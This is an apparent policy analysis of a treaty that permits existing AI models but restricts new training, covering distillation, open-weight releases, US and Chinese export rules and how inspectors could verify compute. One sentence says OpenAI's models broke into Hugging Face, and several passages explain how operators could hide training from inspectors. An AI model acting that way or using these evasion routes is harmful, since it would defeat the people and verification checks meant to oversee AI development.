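AI companies have accused competitors of distilling their models without permission. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. When *Nature* published the paper on R1 that September, DeepSeek replied that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained R1's base model on web pages, which include text written by AI. OpenAI repeated its accusation to a committee of the US Congress in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

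These accusations don't establish how much the Chinese models gained. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that distillation is only part of the reason they have caught up. But training on the answers takes little compute. If the 16 million answers average 1,000 tokens each, they total 16 billion tokens. Training our 70-billion-weight model on all of them would take about 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, still below MIRI's reporting threshold.

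Some companies forbid distillation in their terms. OpenAI's customers may not use its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Meta used to forbid using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, but since 2024 it has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". DeepSeek expressly permits people to distil R1. A use-only policy could turn the stricter terms into law, but enforcing it would be difficult. A company that sees a million questions about mathematics can't easily tell whether they come from schools or from a competitor, and nobody else sees the questions people ask an open-weight model on their own computers. A developer may also distil another model by accident, as DeepSeek's reply suggests, because so much text on the web now comes from AI.

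### Cheaper copies of earlier models

Several developers have already matched an older model with far less computation. Scher compares two open-weight models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion weights and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth as much and did better on the tests he lists. MIRI's limit would have forbidden training the older model but allowed training the newer one with inspectors' approval.

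Better methods were only part of how Alibaba achieved this. In post-training it used larger Qwen3 models as teachers, and the largest took several times more computation to train than MIRI would allow. Under a treaty, the teacher would have to be a model from before the cutoff. But Scher found that the two models were already very close before post-training, so distillation at that stage can't account for the whole saving. The smaller model also costs more to use, because its price per token is about the same and its answers are much longer.

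GPT-2 is another example. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that it cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In early 2026 he trained a model of similar ability in about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell by roughly 2.5× a year, partly because chips became cheaper. By Barnett's figure, computation per dollar grows about 1.3× a year, which leaves around 1.9× a year for better methods and data. This is slower than any of the estimates in the table. It fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small models have gained less from new methods than large ones, though one hobby project is weak evidence.

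At a larger scale, Epoch AI compares gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. Both were trained with the same amount of computation, but the newer model scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. From this and similar comparisons, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

### Should the law restrict research too?

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training because better methods would weaken the limit. As methods improve, fewer chips are needed to train a dangerous model, so inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters. If methods improve 3× a year, MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip within two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough, which particularly worries Scher and colleagues. They say monitoring these computers would be morally undesirable even if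 it were possible.

They also worry about sudden advances, since regulators would have little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different way of building AI might need so little computation that it would fall below any limit.

Scher's later estimate makes the case for restricting research more urgent. He published it a month after the draft and wrote that it was considerably higher than he had expected. At 20× a year, the threshold would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about 11 months.

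Governments could instead lower the training limit every year without restricting research. If training methods became 6 times more efficient each year, a limit that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²¹ within three years to keep new models at the same level. That is less than half of what the draft now lets anyone use without a report. After about seven years, the limit would prohibit the small law firm from fine-tuning a model on its own documents. Lowering the limit also wouldn't undo earlier discoveries of better methods, and Barnett considers such progress almost impossible to reverse. He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

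Limits on research would be hard to enforce. Half the innovations in Barnett's list were possible on eight H100s, and the MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 outside monitored facilities, so inspectors who watched every large data centre could still miss much of the research they were trying to prevent. They would have to watch researchers instead, and Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States might also keep inspectors out of classified programmes, in which case even a government with no secret project couldn't prove it to its rivals. The small number of leading specialists makes enforcement somewhat easier, because others would probably notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project, but this would help less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

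*Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that governments rarely try to monitor research on algorithms, and attributes this to political and practical obstacles, including worries about innovation. Methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train also make a harmless one cheaper, so a ban on this research would keep costs high for hospitals and universities. Barnett accepts that a ban would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks, and thinks the trade-off is worthwhile.

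The ban's scope would also be hard to define. If Epoch AI is right that better data drive most of the progress, a law against new algorithms would miss the main cause. Developers improve their data by filtering out bad web pages, writing practice problems and paying experts to correct answers. Textbook publishers and medical schools do much the same work for students. Governments could forbid the use of such material in large training runs, which inspectors would be reviewing anyway, but they could hardly forbid people to produce it.

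## What happens to the policy when model weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, a government can still limit what developers train next, but it can no longer withdraw that model. Under a use-only policy, this is acceptable for models published before the cutoff date. It is a bigger problem for models whose weights become public around or after that date, whether through a hurried release, a leak or a developer in a country that never adopted the policy.

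### Why nobody can take a release back

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can copy the file exactly, at almost no cost, and secretly keep it on a private computer. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier sections fills 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. Stored at four bits per weight, it downloads in under five minutes and fits on a memory stick. The developer can delete the original from its website, but everyone who downloaded it still has the whole model. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards.

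Once a model's weights are public, people make further versions and share those too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in a 2024 study that once an open-weight model has a capability, it may be impossible to remove that capability from circulation, so restrictions work best before release.

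Unlike a model with public weights, a closed model can be withdrawn from all its users after release, as happened after a US order in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everybody. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, a second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

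The government didn't have to find any users, because Anthropic controlled every copy of the model. If Anthropic had published the weights at release, the letter would have stopped only Anthropic's own service.

This kind of control has a drawback for the country that uses it, because each time a government switches off a closed model, it gives foreign customers another reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They advise such countries to keep open-weight models as a hedge.

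### Which models exist on the cutoff date?

An announced cutoff date encourages developers to publish model weights before it, because people can keep running a published model whatever the government decides later. A later rule change could make a closed model unavailable, even if it predates the cutoff.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 create a similar incentive. They would require a licence to send the weights of certain advanced models abroad but would exempt weights that are already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that this gives companies a reason to release large models quickly, before the rule becomes final.

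There is little sign of such a rush so far. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its 3-trillion-weight GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A few weeks' notice helps only a developer whose model is nearly finished, but governments might negotiate a treaty for years, which would give developers time to train new models to beat the deadline.

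A government could backdate the cutoff to the day it announced the policy. Companies would then gain nothing commercially by rushing, but people would still have whatever the companies published in the meantime. China chose a milder measure, under which exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, including those already under way, while the government decides on the final rule.

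The policy also requires proof of which models existed on the cutoff date. Developers could provide this with a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the model from its hash. A company could give a regulator the hash of an unreleased model before the cutoff and later prove that it was selling the same file. For open-weight models, a public list of hashes would let anyone check that a download was a permitted original. But a compressed or fine-tuned copy would fail the check even if the law allowed it.

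### Leaked, stolen and foreign models

A leak can make a closed model's weights public. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within two weeks somebody had posted them on a public forum.

If thieves copied the weights of GPT-6 Astra after a cutoff at the end of 2026, Astra would still count as an existing model. But the filters and monitoring that led OpenAI to consider the model safe to release would not protect anyone from the stolen copy. A freeze would also make theft more rewarding, because a stolen model normally falls behind within a year or so but could remain among the best until the freeze ended. A use-only policy would therefore need strict security for old closed weights as well as its main limits on new training.

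A harder case is a model that a developer in a country outside the agreement trains after the cutoff and then publishes. If member states forbid its use, their firms must do without a model that competitors elsewhere can run. If they allow it because it is now public, they reward the developer for ignoring the limit, and their own companies could pay for training abroad and download the result at home. As a compromise, member states could forbid companies to host or sell the model but leave private copies alone, which is probably the most that governments could enforce.

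### Can anyone trace a model's ancestry?

A developer could evade the cutoff by training a new model and presenting it as a fine-tuned version of an old one. Inspectors who have both sets of weights can often detect this, because fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to the original. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights and ends up with weights unrelated to the old model's, even if both learned from the same data.

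Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built statistical tests on this principle in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They also designed a test for cases where someone has tried to disguise the relationship. It compares the models' internal activity and still worked after individual layers had been retrained from scratch.

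These tests are good at establishing descent, but enforcing a use-only policy also requires knowing how much training took place after the cutoff. A company that put an old model through a forbidden reinforcement learning run could truthfully show that the result descended from a permitted model. The tests can also miss distillation, because a student model with its own random starting point need not share any weights with its teacher. An inspector who could reach a closed model only through its developer's service couldn't compare the weights.

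Some American legislators still want the law to restrict models based on their ancestry. A section of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that the ban would extend to models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. Contractors would need to know the ancestry of every model they used. That would be a lot of work, because developers seldom document ancestry in any standard way and many models have Chinese ancestors. According to the National Law Review, about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen.

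### How far do open models trail closed ones?

New capabilities usually appear in leading closed models before they appear in open-weight ones, so governments get some warning of what the public will soon be able to download. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway".

Estimates of the gap range from about three to eight months. Epoch AI put the average at around three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The National Law Review reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July, CAISI judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks is four to seven months.

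The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through 41 flaws in a browser engine | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
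| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 trailed the closed models on the network attack but occasionally succeeded. It never achieved the result on the browser flaws that the closed models achieved about half the time. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer could do less with those models than the table shows.

If the gap is still four to eight months, the best public models at the end of 2026 are roughly as capable overall as the closed models of that spring and summer. A government that froze training then would have to accept that level of capability as permanently public. The freeze could keep the gap from closing further, but only if closed weights stayed secure and developers didn't catch up by distillation or training below the limit.

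### Should only additional risk count?

Defenders of open weights often make the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a release adds risk only if it lets people do harm they couldn't do already. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or an older model, they argue, blocking the new release protects nobody and keeps the model from everyone else.

NTIA adopted this standard in 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, but did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for particular risks in advance, and intervene once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also thought that other measures, such as limiting access to dangerous physical materials, would sometimes work better.

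The argument is sound for a single release, but it can fail for a series of them. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser test, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. Somebody could call that increase modest and approve the release, then approve the next model because it was only modestly better than Kimi K3. After several such steps, the public would have a model that nobody would have approved as a single step. The US AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one had the same defect. A use-only policy avoids it by comparing every later model with what was public at the cutoff date.

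Another question is whether "already available" should include closed models. Attackers have used both closed and open-weight models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. A year later, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's open-weight model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Anthropic could detect the first campaign because the attackers depended on its service. A developer can't see what people do with weights they run themselves, so an open-weight model can add risk even when it is no more capable than a closed one.

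### The American dispute over Chinese models

In 2026 American officials considered restricting the use of open-weight models that Chinese companies had already trained, which would have been almost the reverse of a use-only policy. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

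The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot attributed the model's performance to changes in its architecture. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

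American companies that used open models objected quickly. In a letter of 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies said a ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept the models, according to an essay published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Nvidia, Microsoft and other large companies published their own letter two days later. The administration dropped the idea of a ban for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

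Companies on both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones. According to the *New York Times*, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he called harmless open models a public good but wanted mandatory safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. That position fits a use-only policy, though it would also prevent the release of some models that a training threshold allows.

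The Atlantic Council essay asks what a ban would mean for a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, or for a version that an American start-up improves and somebody later hosts in Europe. It also describes a case in which an open model was useful because no company controlled it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with closed models, but the services blocked the work. It then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers.

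As of 15 October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over the distillation allegations, according to Zhou. Congress was still considering the Senate's defence bill and a separate House bill that would keep Chinese models, and software built on them, out of federal agencies. Both bills concerned government purchases, and private companies could still use the models.

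The government has since put more pressure on training. The Commerce Department's new chip rule, described earlier, took effect on 19 November. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some overseas data centres need permission by 17 February 2027 to keep renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Americans can keep running Kimi K3, but Moonshot may have fewer chips to train its successor. The Business Times cites an unnamed person familiar with the company who estimates that Kimi K4 could be delayed until around mid-2027. The rule covers computing power used for any purpose, so it may also limit how many customers Moonshot can serve. For American users, the effect is still much like that of a policy that allows the use of existing models but restricts the training of new ones.

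### China's draft export controls

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed on 16 October to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export controls. For large models, exporters would need a licence to transfer core technology, including weights, if the model met any of three conditions:

- training with at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- at least 2 trillion weights;
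- a place in the global top ten on certain measures.

The size condition matters most at present. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's figures, found that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October, but that four had at least 2 trillion weights. Developers may be able to stay below that size without losing much ability. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times larger. The top-ten condition could still apply to such a model, but it is vague because rankings often disagree.

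The draft treats the same model differently depending on how foreigners access it. The table combines the ministry's explanations as reported by Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

| How people abroad would get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a connection from their own software | No control |
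| By downloading weights that are already public | No control |
| By downloading newly published weights above a threshold | Licence, which the ministry says would be automatic |
| From a data centre outside China that runs the model | Licence, possibly automatic if the Chinese developer owns the equipment |
| By licensing private weights from the developer | Licence |

Beijing would therefore keep online access open and control the transfer of weights, since a company can end access to a service but can't recall a file. The promise of automatic licences for open-source work considerably weakens that control. If developers only have to register before publishing, the government would learn about new open-weight models under the draft but wouldn't stop them. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks it is unclear how the automatic process would work in practice (Shivam,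 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal. Only the registration requirement is in force. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), advises that this requirement already covers licensing weights to foreign companies and that developers can't yet rely on the promised exemptions.

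### What can governments still control after a release?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks people give up on controlling published weights too easily. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that most users get models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach the companies that provide these services. The options NTIA listed in 2024 also included requiring platforms not to offer restricted weights. MacCarthy accepts that some people would still break the law, as they do with guns and pirated films, but he expects a ban to make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary businesses.

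His opponents reply that a ban would stop law-abiding companies, which are not the danger, from using a model while attackers abroad downloaded it anyway. Gomes adds that restrictions can move activity to unmonitored places such as offshore providers or private computers. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools, and a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they don't establish that the restrictions increased the total risk. A ban that drove away nine users in ten could reduce harm even if the tenth became harder to monitor.

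Gomes is more persuasive about who would be harmed by restricting public weights. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips used for AI, according to research he cites. Elsewhere, downloading a small model is often the only way to run AI without sending data abroad. He would keep weights available and build safeguards into the chips that run them, such as a mechanism for confirming what a chip is doing. But that wouldn't help with the millions of chips already in use.

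Rules for hosts would work best for the largest models. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, so it needs 18 H100 chips just to hold it. Most users would rent the chips from a cloud company. Anyone who owned 18 would have to keep them in a declared facility, because the MIRI draft sets the threshold at 16. However, that threshold is based on computing speed, and Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory. Someone could therefore run Kimi K3 on ten H200s without declaring them. A limit based on both memory and speed would close that gap, but smaller models would still run on unregistered equipment.

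## Can inspectors tell running a model from training one?

Inspectors could probably tell training from inference in a large data centre whose owner cooperates, but much of the equipment they would need does not exist yet. Training runs as small as those MIRI wants to forbid would be far harder to detect. In either case, inspectors would have to find out what the chips are computing while the owner tries to keep its model weights and its customers' conversations secret.

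Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four checks. Their working paper, written mostly at the American research institute RAND, assumes that a state may be determined to cheat. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

- the chips did the work their owner declared;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- the declared chips did no other large jobs;
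- nobody is hiding other large groups of chips.

A cheat needs to beat only the weakest of these checks.

### Finding the chips

Larger data centres are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think one with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its buildings and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether one with 1,000 could be found, and expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites, governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians who build data centres.

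Under the MIRI draft, each country would have to give the technical body a register of its chips, update it every 90 days, and announce any transfer two weeks ahead so that inspectors could watch. New chips are easier to follow than old ones because inspectors can start at the few factories that make them. Cameras and tamper-evident seals could then show whether anyone had moved the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

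### Declaring the work and repeating some of it

The operator of a declared data centre would report what its chips had done, including the weights, code and data for each job. Inspectors would pick jobs at random and repeat parts of them on computers they trusted. For inference, they would give the declared model the same prompt and see whether it produced the same answer. For training, they would start from a saved intermediate copy of the weights, repeat a stretch of the run and compare the result with the next saved copy.

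Inspectors would have to repeat only a small number of the declared jobs. If 1% of the declared jobs are false, repeating 300 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, by the formula given earlier for repeated attempts.

However, running the same job twice can give slightly different results, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to accept approximate matches, and a dishonest operator could exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might fake the record of a training run it never carried out, so inspectors would need further tests to catch forgeries.

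*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre, which both sides build and guard, to protect secrets during inspection. While a job runs, trusted hardware records a cryptographic commitment, a short code that can later show whether the job's data have been changed, without revealing them. The operator later sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre. A program there checks the data against the code, tests whether the job obeyed the rules and releases only the result of that test.

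### Measuring power and network traffic

Rerunning declared jobs can't reveal a job that the operator left out, so inspectors would also have to account for all the chips' time. They could attach power meters and compare the electricity used with what the declared jobs should need. An operator might claim that a ten-hour job took fifteen hours and use the other five for something else, so inspectors would need to know how fast a competent operator could run each job. The pattern of power use may also show whether chips are training or running a model, but Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse to check detailed rules.

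Inspectors could miss a forbidden training run that fits within their margin of error. If they could account for 95% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% would equal the work of 5,000 chips. Scher and colleagues assume that chips train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's rated speed, and achieve half that doubled speed in practice. On those assumptions, 5,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days.

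Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit on training new models and a hundred times its limit on modifying existing ones. A verification system that met that standard could still miss many of the runs MIRI would ban.

Network taps would give inspectors more detail. These devices copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and inspectors compare it with the work the operator declared. The most thorough version would tap every link between chips, but manufacturers often build those links into the same package as the chip, so they would have to redesign the hardware to allow taps. Taps also reveal little about encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

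### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast chips can exchange data. With 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than running a model does.

Slow links between groups of chips would severely slow the training of a large model but hardly affect a chatbot. Suppose a developer wants to pre-train the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier sections in three months, updating the weights after every 4 million tokens. That requires an update about every two seconds. Each group of chips works on different text, and at each update the groups have to combine the changes they have calculated, one number for every weight. At two bytes per number, each group has 140 gigabytes to share. Sending that much takes 45 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate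 machines as one cluster. A 1,000-token chatbot answer is about 4 kilobytes, so the same link could carry hundreds of thousands of answers every second.

The MIRI draft would let the technical body impose such limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also suggests hardware that fixes which chips can form a cluster, though it acknowledges that some of these modifications are not ready for use.

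Slow links between servers would not stop a training run that fits inside one server. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips joined by very fast links, with the computing speed of about 180 H100s. On MIRI's assumptions, one rack could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine weeks without exchanging data with another. Inspectors could also slow the links inside the rack, but that would make the largest existing models inefficient to run. Bandwidth limits are therefore better suited to stopping frontier training than to enforcing MIRI's threshold.

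### What exists and what engineers still have to build

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Already in use under other treaties |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Quick to start, but of unknown reliability |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Published methods, with unsolved ways to cheat |
| Power sensors | Suitable sensors and ways to interpret them still needed |
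| Network taps | Perhaps months for simple devices, longer for the most thorough ones |
| Security features inside chips | Early versions on sale, stronger ones probably years away |

The early versions include confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on their combined data without showing each other the data. AISI has used it to test AI models confidentially in a pilot project with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential computing and related technology.

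Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that could resist a state cheating in secret. Owners would then need to replace or modify their existing chips, which would take at least another year or two. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. They judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious work. Baker and colleagues give no date and list many unsolved problems. Miles Brundage contributed to both the Harack and Baker reports, and Scher contributed to Harack's, so the two reports' shared optimism is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

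Little of that serious work had begun by 2025. Baker and colleagues mention grants totaling $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware methods in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect that if a treaty took effect before the technology was ready, operators would have to keep inspectors on site continuously or switch off their chips. Slow progress on verification could therefore prevent people from using existing models.

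Until then, governments would depend heavily on people who know what a company is doing. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Secrets are hard to keep among so many people, especially if whistleblowers can expect protection and a reward. But a handful of people can fine-tune a model, and companies may need fewer staff for large projects as AI takes over more of the work.

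### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise than pre-training because the chips spend much of their time running the model. A large group of chips can generate attempts at problems while a smaller group uses the scored attempts to update the weights. The larger group needs only modest network links, and its power use may resemble that of a busy chatbot service.

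The smaller group does have to send the updated weights back. For our model, that means a 140-gigabyte file each time, which a network tap could detect. If the developer trains an adapter instead, the file can be smaller than one gigabyte and look like an ordinary software update.

Rerunning a sample of the declared computations would work better here. Inspectors could keep a hash of each permitted model and check whether the declared answers came from those exact weights. Once training had changed the weights enough, the answers would no longer match. An operator could avoid this check by not declaring the model's attempts at training tasks, but it would then have to hide the chip time they used. It could also honestly declare the attempts as ordinary use of an old model, then send them to an undeclared cluster for training. Inspectors would have to find that cluster, which might be small.

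### Training across distant sites

Developers can also split a run among many small sites connected by the internet, with each site training alone for a hundred or more updates before it shares its changes with the others. With our two-second updates and a link of 25 gigabits per second, sharing after every hundred updates would take 45 seconds out of about every four minutes. A bandwidth limit would have to be roughly a hundred times tighter to hinder this method as much as it hinders ordinary training. A text chatbot could still work under such a limit, but a model spread over several servers might not.

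The largest run of this kind with published details appears to be Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is nearly half of MIRI's limit for a new model and 48 times the level at which a developer would have to report the run. This is still tiny compared with frontier training, but it shows that distance between computers alone won't keep developers below the draft's thresholds.

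Harack and colleagues assume distributed training will work with little loss of efficiency and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues think site inspections would struggle, but that tracking chips from the factory and rewarding whistleblowers could still work. If people could train dangerous models on thousands of home computers, tracking AI chips would be of little use, and governments would have to hope that one of the many participants reported it.

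### What sixteen unmonitored chips can do

Under the assumptions above, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues think two years is impractical enough to deter people.

Scher and colleagues don't say how long an unmonitored cluster would take to reach the limit on modifying old models, which is 10²³ FLOP. It would take about 73 days. Anyone with $500,000 worth of chips could therefore break that limit in less than three months without an inspector ever visiting. To make such a run take two years, the draft would have to allow fewer than two unmonitored chips. They say the threshold may have to fall to eight chips, but that would extend the time to only about five months.

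Memory would limit these runs more than speed would. Standard training methods store about 16 bytes for each weight, so fully training our 70-billion-weight model takes about 1,120 gigabytes, and 16 H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes. Someone who wanted to modify a much larger model on those chips would have to train an adapter or use slower methods that save memory.

Owners could also pool their chips. Ten owners with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if working over the internet didn't slow them down. The draft forbids networking small groups of chips like this, but nobody would be monitoring them.

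### The American rule on remote access

The US rule of November 2026 is a more modest control that governments can apply without new hardware. Its purpose differs from MIRI's. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule is mainly meant to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of computing power elsewhere. It would not slow training by American companies.

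The rule applies when a data centre provides such a company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 47 times MIRI's threshold of 16. On MIRI's assumptions, a Chinese company renting just under that amount could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days without triggering the rule.

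Officials check who uses the chips and mostly ignore what the chips compute. Suppliers have to obtain records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre refuses, the government presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Capacity at separate sites counts together if the sites share work. According to the National Law Review (2026), chips already installed abroad can also need a new licence if the data centre later takes on a restricted customer.

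The rule treats training and inference alike, apart from an exemption for systems that only recommend products or content. Suppliers qualify for that exemption by submitting information about the customer, and nobody has to measure the work the chips do. A use-only treaty could adopt these methods to track chips and their users, but an accurate customer list wouldn't show whether a permitted customer was running an old model or training a new one.

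### Dangerous use of old models

Inspectors would find it even harder to rule out dangerous use of an existing model than to rule out training of a new one. A large training run keeps many chips busy on one task for weeks and produces a new set of weights. Dangerous use may need only a few chips, and its computation looks the same as that of harmless use. To tell them apart, somebody has to examine what the user asked and what the model answered.

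AI companies already monitor conversations for some risks, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough that monitoring is, and they expect it to become more difficult and expensive as models become more capable. It also requires access to the conversations, which a person running our model on two H100s at home can keep private.

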